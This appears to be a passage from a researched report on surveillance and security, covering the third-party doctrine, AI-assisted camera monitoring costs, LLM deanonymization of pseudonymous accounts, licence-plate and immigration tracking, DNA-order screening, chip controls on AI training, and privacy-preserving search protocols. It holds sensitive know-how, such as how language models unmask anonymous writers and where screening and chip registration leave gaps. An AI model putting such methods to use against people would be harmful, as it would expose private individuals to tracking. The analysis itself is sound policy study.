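The Fourth Amendment normally requires a warrant for a search, but in the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that people lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. This rule is called the third-party doctrine. *United States v. Miller* (1976) applied it to bank records and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) to the phone numbers a person dials. Since almost everything people do on a phone now passes through a company, the doctrine covers far more information about their lives than it did then.

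The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records, containing nearly 13,000 points, without a warrant. Five of the nine justices held that this was a search, but they called their decision narrow and did not overrule the older cases.

A second case concerned whether a few hours of data deserve the same protection. After a bank robbery in Virginia in 2019, police served Google with a geofence warrant, which demands data on every phone that was near a given place at a given time. Police who have no suspect use such a warrant to find one by examining bystanders' data. On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court held by six votes to three that obtaining the data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that users do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary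 things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the justices left lower courts to decide whether this warrant was specific enough. Police therefore need a valid warrant to obtain such data, and geofence warrants may still qualify.

Neither ruling was about buying data. In 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercially available data. *Chatrie* weakens the idea that people give up their privacy by letting an app record where they are, but a court would still have to decide that a purchase counts as a search. Until one does, police who need a warrant to get two hours of location data from Google may be able to buy months of similar records from a broker.

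In 2015 Congress banned the bulk collection of Americans' records under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and EPIC describes buying data as a way around that ban. Congress could close this gap by requiring a warrant for such purchases. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 that would have done so, but the Senate did not pass it.

The Defense Intelligence Agency also told Congress that its staff had searched the American part of its location data only five times in two and a half years, each time with special permission. Those searches were limited by an internal rule, which the agency can change on its own. A contract for "any lawful use" would let officials search the same data with an AI model as often as they liked.

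### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) prints the main terms, which let the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes but not for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Three days later they added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance that expressly covers commercially acquired personal data. They also excluded the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies, which would need a new agreement. The written terms gave OpenAI much of what the Pentagon had refused to give Anthropic.

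Tech Policy Press points to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in the ban, which are open to dispute and could weaken it considerably. For example, an analyst who searches a bulk file for one foreign agent may run millions of Americans' records through the model without intending to monitor any of them.

OpenAI is better placed to notice a breach than Anthropic was. It runs the models in the cloud, with its own classifiers and staff who have security clearance, whereas Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude. A classifier could probably spot a request to follow a named American, but it might not recognise that a list of anonymous device numbers belongs to people in Ohio.

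A company's refusal can't stop the government for long if the government has other suppliers. Patel predicts that by 2028 freely downloadable models will be good enough to take notes on a camera feed, and that officials will then need nobody's permission. Police in China already appear to run such models on their own computers. A law would restrict a government agency regardless of which model it used.

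### The price of watching every camera

Patel also estimates what it would cost to have AI look at every security camera in the United States. He assumes 100 million cameras, one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame (tokens are the units in which models process text and images) and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. For each camera:

frames per year = 31,536,000 seconds ÷ 10 = 3.15 million

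tokens per year = 3.15 million × 1,000 = 3.15 billion

cost per year = 3,150 × $0.10 = $315

The total for 100 million cameras is $31.5 billion, or about $90 per American. That is less than the $140 per person Bostrom assumed for his worldwide system, and Patel's figure is better supported because he shows his calculation.

This estimate covers only the price of feeding images to a model. Having the model also write 50 tokens about each frame, at a typical price of 40 cents per million tokens, would add $6 billion a year. Sending the images would cost little where a camera has broadband, since a 100-kilobyte image every ten seconds uses a tiny part of an ordinary connection. Over a mobile network at $1 per gigabyte, it would add $315 per camera a year.

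Picture quality is a bigger problem. A thousand tokens typically cover less than a million pixels, which is enough to see a man carrying a bag but often too little to read a number plate or recognise a distant face. In the ten seconds between frames, a pedestrian walks about 14 metres and a car in town travels about 140, so many people would appear in one frame or none, and a stabbing could easily be missed. One frame per second would catch far more but cost ten times as much, about $315 billion a year.

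Access to the cameras could be harder to obtain than computing power. Most of them belong to shops, offices and households, many record only to a local disk, and no agency is connected to them all. The government would have to persuade, pay or compel millions of owners, and lower token prices would not make that politically easier.

Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to keep falling tenfold each year, which would reduce the $31.5 billion to about $3 million after four years. If prices fell threefold each year, it would be $390 million, and if they fell by 30 per cent a year, $7.6 billion. Model prices have fallen very fast in recent years, but much of the decline came from making smaller models as good as large ones, which cannot go on indefinitely. The federal government could afford even the $7.6 billion.

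The cost of responding to what the model detects would fall much more slowly. At Patel's frame rate, the cameras produce 864 billion frames a day. The figures below are based on a reviewer who earns $50,000 a year, works 1,800 hours a year and spends ten minutes on each false alarm.

| Frames wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Reviewers | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86,400 | 2,900 | $150 million |
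| 1 in 1 million | 864,000 | 29,000 | $1.5 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8.6 million | 290,000 | $15 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 86 million | 2.9 million | $150 billion |

At the one-in-a-million rate, if reviewers sent a patrol to a tenth of the alarms, officers would make 86,000 pointless trips a day. A second model could do some of the reviewing, but it would tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

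None of this does much to protect someone the government already wants to follow. An official can look up where a particular journalist went last month without dealing with false alarms or sending out patrols. Searchable notes on every camera feed would make that kind of search easy long before they made it practical to identify an unknown killer.

### Naming anonymous writers

Language models can also work out who is behind a pseudonym. In February 2026, Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues published *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, which reports tests on accounts whose owners the researchers already knew. An AI agent with web access correctly named about two-thirds of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and about 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. In tests that matched accounts across two collections, the best method found 68 per cent of the true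 matches at a precision of 90 per cent, meaning that 90 per cent of the matches it proposed were right. The best older method found almost none at that precision.

Language models can also help identify people from interviews after their names have been removed. Tianshi Li, a privacy researcher, examined 24 interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published in anonymised form. Li used ordinary commercial models to link six of them to specific scientific papers, and in some cases to a single person.

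These tests probably understate how hard it would be to identify a careful writer. The Hacker News users had linked their accounts to their real names, and the researchers removed those links before the test. Someone hiding from the police would reveal less. Still, each attempt cost only a few dollars. If the results held for a million similar accounts, an agency could obtain about 670,000 correct names and 74,000 wrong ones for a few million dollars.

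Officials usually identify an anonymous account by sending the technology company a subpoena, which gives the user a chance to object. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that the Department of Homeland Security had sent companies hundreds of subpoenas for the names behind accounts that criticised or tracked immigration officers. Some users learned of the demands and went to court, and the department withdrew several. With a language model, officials could guess the name from public posts without telling the company, the user or a judge.

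The same ability could save police days of work when they trace a death threat, but it only links an account to a person. Judging whether that person is dangerous remains as hard as it was for OpenAI's reviewers, and an error rate of one name in ten is far too high to justify a raid.

### The NSA's phone records

From 2006 to 2015, the NSA collected records of most Americans' phone calls under court orders and searched them for terrorists. The records included the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. Analysts started with a number they suspected of terrorist links, then looked at its contacts and their contacts. In the program's original form, they also looked one step further. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, calculated that if each number had 75 new contacts, a three-step search would reach about 420,000 numbers.

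In 2014 the board examined the programme, including classified details of 12 cases that the government presented as successes. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The records had arguably identified one previously unknown suspect, the San Diego taxi driver behind the al-Shabab donation. He was not planning an attack. A separate review group appointed by President Obama had found that the programme was not essential to preventing attacks.

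A narrower replacement, under which phone companies kept the records until the NSA asked for them, did little better. The board reported in 2020 that the replacement program had cost $100 million over four years and had twice given the FBI information it did not already have. One of those tips led to an investigation.

Officials defended the programme by citing Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers of 11 September 2001. He had called a known al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego, but the NSA had not realised he was in the United States. Officials also valued searches that found no links, because these could reassure them that a foreign plotter had no American contacts. The board replied that the agencies already knew a good deal about al-Mihdhar but had failed to share it, and that they could have obtained his phone records with an ordinary legal order.

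AI could have helped with part of this. Suppose a search of 420,000 numbers includes ten real accomplices, and software finds nearly all of them with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. It would flag about 430 numbers, of which about one in 43 would belong to an accomplice. Investigators could check a list of that length, which is manageable because starting with a known suspect has already narrowed the search. But call records may contain too little information to support so low an error rate.

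The shortage of analysts was therefore only part of the problem. When the NSA produced a lead, the FBI usually had it already, so faster software would mostly have produced the same leads sooner. AI might do better with data that no investigator has read, such as the content of messages, but there would still be very few people to find.

### Flock's licence-plate network

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, runs a network of more than 80,000 roadside cameras for police, businesses and housing associations. The cameras photograph every passing car and record its plate, make, colour and features such as stickers or roof racks. They check plates against lists of stolen and wanted cars, and the company normally deletes the data after 30 days. Police can search the records without a warrant, and many forces share theirs with others across the country.

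The network helped in one of the largest manhunts of 2025. In December a gunman killed two students at Brown University in Rhode Island. A witness told police about a suspicious man and a grey car, and officers used Flock's cameras to follow the car and identify the person who had rented it. They found him dead in a storage unit in New Hampshire and linked him to the murder of a professor near Boston. The cameras had photographed the car repeatedly, but police didn't know it was relevant until the witness came forward.

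Flock says its cameras help solve about 10 per cent of reported crime in the United States. That figure comes from a study by the company's own employees, and independent evidence for an effect that large is lacking.

Officers have also used the network for private and political ends. A police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, tracked his former girlfriend and her new partner with more than 200 searches. In May 2025 a sheriff's officer in Texas searched cameras across the country for a woman, giving as the reason that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said he was worried about her safety, but documents that emerged later showed that his office had opened an investigation into the foetus's death. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, examined records of 12 million searches and found that more than 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests.

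These cases became known because Flock logs each search and the reason an officer gives. The log helps outsiders discover abuse afterwards, but an officer can type "investigation" and leave almost nothing to check. Requiring a case number and auditing a random sample of searches would make abuse harder to hide.

### Immigration enforcement

In 2025 the news site 404 Media found that local police had run more than 4,000 searches of Flock's camera network for federal immigration officers or with immigration as the stated reason. Some of the police were in states that restrict such help. Flock, which had said it had no federal contracts, then admitted to running trials with federal agencies, including the border agency, and paused them. The cameras, which towns had bought to find stolen cars and missing children, could be used for deportations without new hardware.

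Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has bought access to commercial phone location data. According to 404 Media, the agency uses an app from the data company Palantir that maps people it might deport and scores how likely each is to live at a given address, based partly on government health records. ICE officers can also photograph people on the street with a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that compares their faces with about 200 million government images.

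Searching so many images makes mistakes likely. At the error rate the Metropolitan Police's software had in laboratory tests, comparing one person with 200 million images would produce about three false matches. ICE uses different software and can keep only the closest match, but that match may still be a lookalike. In one Oregon case, the app gave two different names for the same woman.

A system that searches a whole population for offenders is right much more often in immigration enforcement than in counterterrorism, because its targets are far more common. The Pew Research Center estimated that 14 million people lived in the United States without legal status in 2023, about one resident in 24. If a system found 99 per cent of them with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, about 98 per cent of its flags would be right. If it looked for 300 dangerous people with the same error rates,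 only about one flag in a thousand would be right. An agency that builds a system to look for terrorists will therefore find that it works far better on common violations, and will be tempted to use it for them.

Even with high precision, the system would wrongly flag about 326,000 citizens and legal residents at those rates. An immigration arrest can mean weeks in detention before anyone corrects the mistake.

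The Department of Homeland Security says it gives priority to dangerous criminals, and its tools can help locate them. But 73 per cent of the people ICE took into custody in October and November 2025 had no criminal conviction, and 5 per cent had been convicted of a violent crime, according to figures obtained by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

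## Screening DNA orders and tracking AI chips

Some attacks need an ingredient that only a few companies sell. Supply control means monitoring the sale and use of that ingredient instead of monitoring everyone who might commit the attack. Governments have long guarded plutonium and enriched uranium this way. Biosecurity researchers want to do the same with synthetic DNA, which most routes to an engineered pandemic require, and some AI researchers want to do it with the chips used to train advanced models.

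### Why supply control flags fewer people

In the earlier example, software with a sensitivity of 99 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent flagged about 300,000 innocent people in a country of 300 million. Suppose instead that the attack needs an ingredient that only 5,000 people buy, and that five of them plan to misuse it. The base rate is now one in 1,000, and the same software gives:

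precision = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.5

The software would flag about ten buyers, and half of those flags would be right.

Five attackers among 5,000 buyers is probably far too high an estimate. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from an American think tank, says there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. If only one of the 5,000 were an attacker, only about one in six flagged buyers would be an attacker. But the software would still wrongly flag only five people, because the number of false flags depends mainly on how many people it checks. Investigators could look into all five within days.

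Police who narrow a search usually risk excluding the attacker. That risk is smaller when they narrow it to people who have obtained a particular ingredient, if the attack cannot be carried out without it. Other dangerous people could still do harm by other means, and police would not find them through supply control.

### What a DNA company checks

Biologists order custom DNA online from companies that make it and mail it to them. Sequence screening compares each order with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. A customer check then verifies that the buyer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the material, based on, for instance, their employer and publications.

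DNA orders need both a sequence check and a customer check because vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses. The customer check also provides evidence that checking the sequence again could not.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists a screening program whose maker reports a false positive rate below 2 per cent. If 5,000 customers each placed 50 orders a year, a rate of 2 per cent would produce 5,000 false flags a year. Three full-time staff could check them if each took an hour. Many would come from the same customers, since a laboratory that studies a dangerous virus orders parts of it repeatedly.

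Checking customers used to cost much more than screening sequences, which free software can do. IFP cites a study in which AI reduced the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18 without losing accuracy. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so a human check would add 7 to 20 per cent to the price and an AI-assisted check less than 2 per cent.

### Who has to screen

Screening was voluntary at first. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* reports that leading DNA companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to check sequences and customers. The US government published voluntary guidance the next year. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government later made screening a condition of federal research funding, but an executive order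 in mid-2025 left that requirement in doubt.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems. Previously, suppliers vouched for themselves. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

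The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a later president could change it. In Wang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, the bioengineer Drew Endy calls the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do the work. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, also welcomes the policy but points out that it leaves out shorter pieces of DNA. He hopes suppliers will choose to screen all their customers.

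Congress could close the gap for private buyers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill by senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers to screen orders. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports a public call in June for such a law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) says the signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and leaders of American DNA companies. A law would help careful DNA companies by making careless competitors bear the same screening costs, and it would give AI companies a safeguard that still works when a chatbot fails to refuse a dangerous request.

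Neither Britain nor the European Union required screening in June 2026, according to IFP. The British government had named mandatory screening a priority, and the EU had included screening in its planned Biotech Act. American rules may influence foreign companies sooner. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that companies abroad may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. IFP found at least one German supplier that had improved its screening because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

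### How many companies need to take part

About 200 companies make gene-length DNA. A third are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11 per cent in the EU. According to Longterm Wiki, IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, counted more than 700 companies in 81 countries across the whole market, including resellers and makers of desktop DNA synthesisers. More than 500 of them would need to screen orders to be sure of complying with local rules, such as export controls.

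It is unclear how many companies screen their orders. The consortium has said that its members hold about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, but an attacker needs only one company that doesn't screen, however small. Several tests have found that a determined buyer could obtain dangerous sequences from companies that screened badly or not at all.

IFP wants more than 80 per cent of companies to screen by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) repeated these targets in November. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, wrote both that paper and IFP's guide.

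A simple calculation shows why 80 per cent might be useful. Suppose that companies which screen catch 90 per cent of dangerous orders, and that an attacker chooses a company at random. With 80 per cent of companies screening, the attacker fails 72 per cent of the time. If half of those who fail are arrested or give up, and the rest try again, the chance of eventually succeeding is:

0.28 / (1 − 0.72 × 0.5) ≈ 44%

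| Companies that screen | Attackers who eventually succeed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

In IFP's more detailed model, patchy screening also achieves almost nothing, and the benefit grows quickly once more than half the companies take part. But the result depends on what happens after a company refuses an order. If nobody investigates and the attacker never gives up, any gap in screening will eventually let the attacker get the order filled.

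Deterrence also depends on attackers not knowing which companies screen. IFP compares screening with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars had the device, because thieves could not tell which cars had it. The comparison is imperfect, since a car thief takes the risk again with every theft, while someone planning an epidemic may need to succeed only once. Still, the risk of being stopped before the attack might deter even an attacker who does not fear prison.

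IFP therefore opposes publishing lists of companies that screen, but the new American policy requires one. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says that the health department will maintain a public list of approved suppliers, which researchers need in order to follow the rules. A law covering every supplier would ease this conflict, because a company's absence from the list would no longer suggest that it was free to skip screening.

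### Desktop machines

Desktop synthesisers let a laboratory print DNA itself, so no outside company sees the order. The new policy requires any new synthesiser that a federally funded laboratory buys to block jobs that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

Machines already in laboratories are a harder problem. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, points out in Wang's report that the policy covers only new ones. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back. IFP says the number in use is still small and that manufacturers could build in controls far more easily now than after selling thousands more. It also says nobody in the world works full-time on securing the machines.

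### A draft agreement on AI chips

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which makes large projects hard to hide. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty that relies on this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce the treaty. No government has adopted the plan, but it describes in unusual detail how a ban on dangerous AI development could extend to small groups.

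The draft measures a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. It sets these limits:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Only with approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with narrow exceptions |

Under a separate rule, anyone with chips more powerful in total than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a registered facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters and would update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors could watch the chips with tamper-proof cameras, measure their power use and rerun declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

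New chips would be fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the lithography machines needed to make them.

Existing chips are harder to find, especially in small numbers. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and those of more than 100 within 100 days. Finding clusters near the 16-chip limit would take until the second year. Governments would have to rely on sales records, informants, offers to buy chips and officers posing as dealers. Informants are less likely to help against a group of three friends than against a company with hundreds of employees.

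### What a small group could train in a year

A group with 16 H100s would be at the limit and would not have to register. Scher and colleagues assume that each chip performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which they consider realistic but optimistic. In a year, the group could therefore perform:

16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 5 × 10²³ operations

This is half the amount that would trigger the ban. It is somewhat more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and about a tenth of what it used to train gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025. Reaching the banned level would take two years, about as long as governments might need to find the smallest clusters that have to register.

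The group would pass 10²² operations after about a week. It would then be breaking the law unless it had approval, but no inspector would be watching its chips. The chips would draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a powerful home charger for an electric car, which satellites would not detect. Police could look for unusual electricity use in homes and offices, as the authorities in Xinjiang do, but they would then be monitoring everyone again.

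### How the controls weaken

Technical progress gradually makes both ingredients easier to get or less necessary:

| Change | Synthetic DNA | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper equipment | In 2002 the first synthetic poliovirus genome cost $300,000; the material now costs less than $1,000 | The same computing power costs less each year |
| Better methods | Laboratories are getting better at joining short pieces, which are harder to screen | A model of given ability needs about a third as much computing each year |
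| Hardware already sold | The American policy leaves out older desktop machines | Smugglers may have taken 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China |
| Public information | Many virus genomes are online | Anyone can download powerful models |

More efficient training methods could make the chip limit useless within a few years. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years to provide the same protection. After four years, the limit would be a fifth of a chip, about the power of a top gaming graphics card. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor ordinary computers and say that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable".

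Their answer is to ban most research that makes training more efficient. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, and propose that governments interview these researchers and keep track of where they work. This would mean monitoring people, though only a tiny fraction of the population. The ban would also restrict what scientists may study and publish, which is a much heavier burden than registering a machine.

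Smuggled hardware matters less over time because AI chips typically last only a few years. But even 100,000 missing H100s would be enough for 6,250 sets of 16 chips.

Models already released also weaken the chip limits, because a group can download one instead of training its own. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had published many of them. The draft would let people keep using these models but would ban further training of more than 10²³ operations. Sixteen H100s could exceed that limit in about ten weeks. If an existing model can already help with an attack, a group would only need to run it, which takes far less computing than training it did.

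### Whether a delay is worth the cost

Supporters of supply control accept that it will weaken. IFP wants screening to allow time for vaccines, protective equipment and other defences. The rollout of covid vaccines was the fastest in history, yet poor countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. A control that held for even a few years could therefore save many lives, provided governments used the time to prepare and did not treat screening as a substitute.

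Time may be short. In an eight-week laboratory experiment with 153 novices, language models from mid-2025 did not substantially help them complete all the tasks needed to make a virus. But the group with access to the models did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks, and models have improved greatly since then.

Making an attack harder also helps. An attacker who must find a careless supplier, buy an old machine or recruit another specialist needs more time and leaves more evidence. Some attackers will make mistakes or give up. A control can therefore be worth keeping even if a skilled and patient attacker could evade it.

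Overseeing suppliers takes far fewer staff than monitoring a population. Five auditors could cover all 200 companies that make gene-length DNA if each company got a one-week visit every year. Bostrom's system would need about 280,000 officers even if its software made very few mistakes. A wrong flag is also usually less harmful to a DNA customer, who may only have to explain a delayed order. Under the new American policy, screening systems will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, which increases that harm somewhat because a biologist could end up in police files for ordinary research.

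The financial case for DNA screening looks good but is uncertain. In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) cite a British estimate of £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent and expect similar results in the United States. IFP gives the net benefit in Britain as £150 million a year, which at that ratio implies a cost of about £60 million a year. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding pandemics, and nobody knows how likely an engineered pandemic is or how many attackers screening would stop. But if the cost estimate is right, even a small reduction in the risk would justify the spending, since a pandemic can cost a large economy hundreds of billions of pounds.

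Chip controls on the scale MIRI proposes would be much more burdensome. They would halt a large part of AI research and give inspectors access to private data centres, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse some of these powers. Someone who thinks superhuman AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone may accept that burden, while someone who thinks the danger is remote will probably want narrower rules, such as registering only the largest clusters.

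### When the ingredient is everywhere

Supply control fails when an attack needs only common items. Bostrom illustrates this with an imaginary bomb made of glass, metal and a battery, and it is already true of attacks with knives or cars. A government can record sales of a common product, but it is then monitoring almost the whole population.

The identity checks at Xinjiang's petrol pumps are a form of supply control with this weakness, since nearly every driver needs petrol.

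The same could happen to synthetic DNA if cheap machines without controls became as common as office printers, and to AI if ordinary computers could train dangerous models. Governments could still strengthen defences that work against any attacker, but they would have to monitor people to stop an attack before it began.

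## Designs that reveal only the suspect

If a dangerous ingredient is too common to control, a government may have to monitor people, but it does not have to learn everything about them. In a 2018 talk, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel described a police officer who suspects that a bag contains a bomb. The officer can open the bag and see everything inside, or leave it shut and learn nothing. A bomb-sniffing dog that never makes a mistake would let the officer learn only whether there is a bomb. The owner can also see that the officer used a dog and hear whether it barked.

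Garfinkel accepts that security and privacy often conflict, but he objects that people argue over how much of one to give up for the other when better technology could reduce the conflict. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020), which Garfinkel co-wrote, develops this idea. Structured transparency means designing a flow of information so that an authority learns the answer it is entitled to and nothing else. The secret ballot is an old example, since it reveals the total but not who voted for whom.

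Trask and colleagues identify three obstacles. Anyone who receives information can copy it and use it for something else. Facts are also often recorded together, so a doorman who only needs to know a customer's age sees the name and address on the driving licence too. And an overseer who sees everything to prevent misuse could also misuse it. Cryptography can help with the last two obstacles, by proving a single fact from the licence or by letting an auditor check a calculation without reading the data. The researchers think no technology can fully solve the copying problem.

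They divide the task into five parts:

| Part | Requirement | Example of what it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Those who process the data cannot read it | An analyst looks up a former partner |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work backwards from the answer to the data | A published statistic exposes one patient |
| Input verification | The data really come from the stated source | An agency slips in a false list |
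| Output verification | The system ran the agreed calculation | Staff run a different search |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules alone | A minister adds critics to the targets |

### A sealed AI and its controls

The engineer Eric Drexler, who suggested the name "structured transparency", applies it to terrorism in *Security without Dystopia*. In his sketch, AI systems on a sealed computer read detailed data about the population and follow any clue, but they can report only specific threats. Investigators may then ask a limited number of questions about that case. Strong evidence of a serious threat lets them obtain more information, much as a subpoena does. Bostrom's proposal to monitor everyone hides faces and blurs bodies, but it sends recordings to human officers far more freely.

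Drexler's design relies on several controls, and each allows some abuse that another has to prevent. A limit on queries makes mass surveillance impractical. An agency that could look up 10,000 people a year would need 30,000 years to cover a country of 300 million. But 10,000 queries are more than enough to follow every journalist who investigates the government, so the system also needs a filter that rejects queries unrelated to an open case.

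Time windows let police search recent records while older ones stay sealed. A 30-day window would suit a hunt for a gunman, but it would miss most of a plot that took a year to prepare. Redaction hides names and faces until an investigator shows a good reason to see them. It protects people less than it used to, because language models can now identify many anonymous writers from what they write.

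Encryption can also require several key-holders to approve a sensitive search. Suppose any three of five must agree, and each has a 10 per cent chance of approving an improper request. The request succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time if they decide independently, but 10 per cent of the time if they all follow the same minister's instructions, which is no safer than having one key-holder.

A tamper-evident log records each search so that nobody can secretly alter the record later. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry changes all the later hashes, and an outsider who saved a recent hash will notice. The log cannot show whether the reason an officer typed was true, a weakness it shares with the search records kept by Flock, the licence-plate company.

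### Finding a bank robber among 150,000 phones

Police can already use some of this cryptography for simple searches. In the "High Country Bandits" case, the FBI obtained the numbers of about 150,000 phones that had been near three American banks when robbers struck. Only one phone had been near all three at the right times. The FBI arrested its owner and proved that he was one of the robbers. But it had also received the numbers of about 150,000 other people, and there was no established procedure to ensure that it deleted them.

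Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, proposed a way to run the same search without exposing the bystanders. It uses private set intersection, a method for finding the entries that several lists share without revealing the rest. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, describe a faster version. It needs several agencies, for example one from each branch of government, and works as follows:

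1. A data store holds the phone numbers from each robbery under encryption that only all the agencies together can remove. This encryption is random, so the same number looks different each time and nobody can compare the lists.
2. Each agency in turn removes its own layer of encryption and adds a temporary one. The temporary layers are not random, so the same number ends up looking the same in every list. The other agencies' layers keep it unreadable throughout.
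3. The agencies compare the lists and count the entries that appear in all of them. They still cannot read any number.
4. If there are far more matches than expected, any agency can delete its temporary key, and the numbers stay hidden. Otherwise the agencies decrypt the matches and nothing else.

The method works because the agencies can add and remove their layers in any order. To add a temporary layer, an agency raises the number m to the power of its secret key k, divides by a large prime p and keeps the remainder:

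encrypted number = mᵏ mod p

Suppose m is 5, p is 23 and two agencies have the keys 3 and 7. The agency with key 3 turns 5 into 10, because 5³ is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 23. The agency with key 7 then turns 10 into 14. In the opposite order, 5 becomes 17 and then 14, the same result. Real systems use primes with hundreds of digits, which makes it impractical to work out the keys.

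With this protocol, the FBI would have received one phone number instead of 150,000. The 2014 version took 116.2 minutes to process that many entries. The 2016 version took 10.5 minutes on three servers, mainly because it processed many entries at once on better hardware. If the time grows in proportion to the number of entries, the same servers could process 300 million in about two weeks. Computing time is therefore a weak reason to collect everyone's numbers in readable form.

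The protocol protects bystanders only if the agencies follow its steps and at least one refuses to collude. If all of them collude, they can decrypt everything. The lists also have to be genuine. An agency could pass off the phone numbers of 500 activists as a list from a crime scene, intersect it with records from a protest, and learn which activists had attended. Requiring phone companies to sign their lists would make this harder.

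Private set intersection is most useful when a crime leaves several distinctive traces. Suppose 5 million phones are in use in a region and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being near any one bank robbery. After two robberies, about 500 innocent phones would have been near both. After three, about five would have been near them all, and after four, there would be only a 5 per cent chance that any had. Real journeys are not independent, so a delivery driver who regularly passes all the banks could still match.

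Segal and colleagues also designed a protocol for tracing a suspect's contacts, the kind of search the NSA ran on phone records. On data from a Slovak social network, their system collected 27,338 encrypted entries in under two minutes. The protocol does not trace contacts through numbers that have very many of them, because that would link everyone who had called the same pizza restaurant. The agencies would then intersect the encrypted results with another list, such as phones near a crime, before reading any names. The protocol would have made the NSA's searches much less intrusive, but it would not have produced better leads.

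### A mathematical guarantee for everyone else

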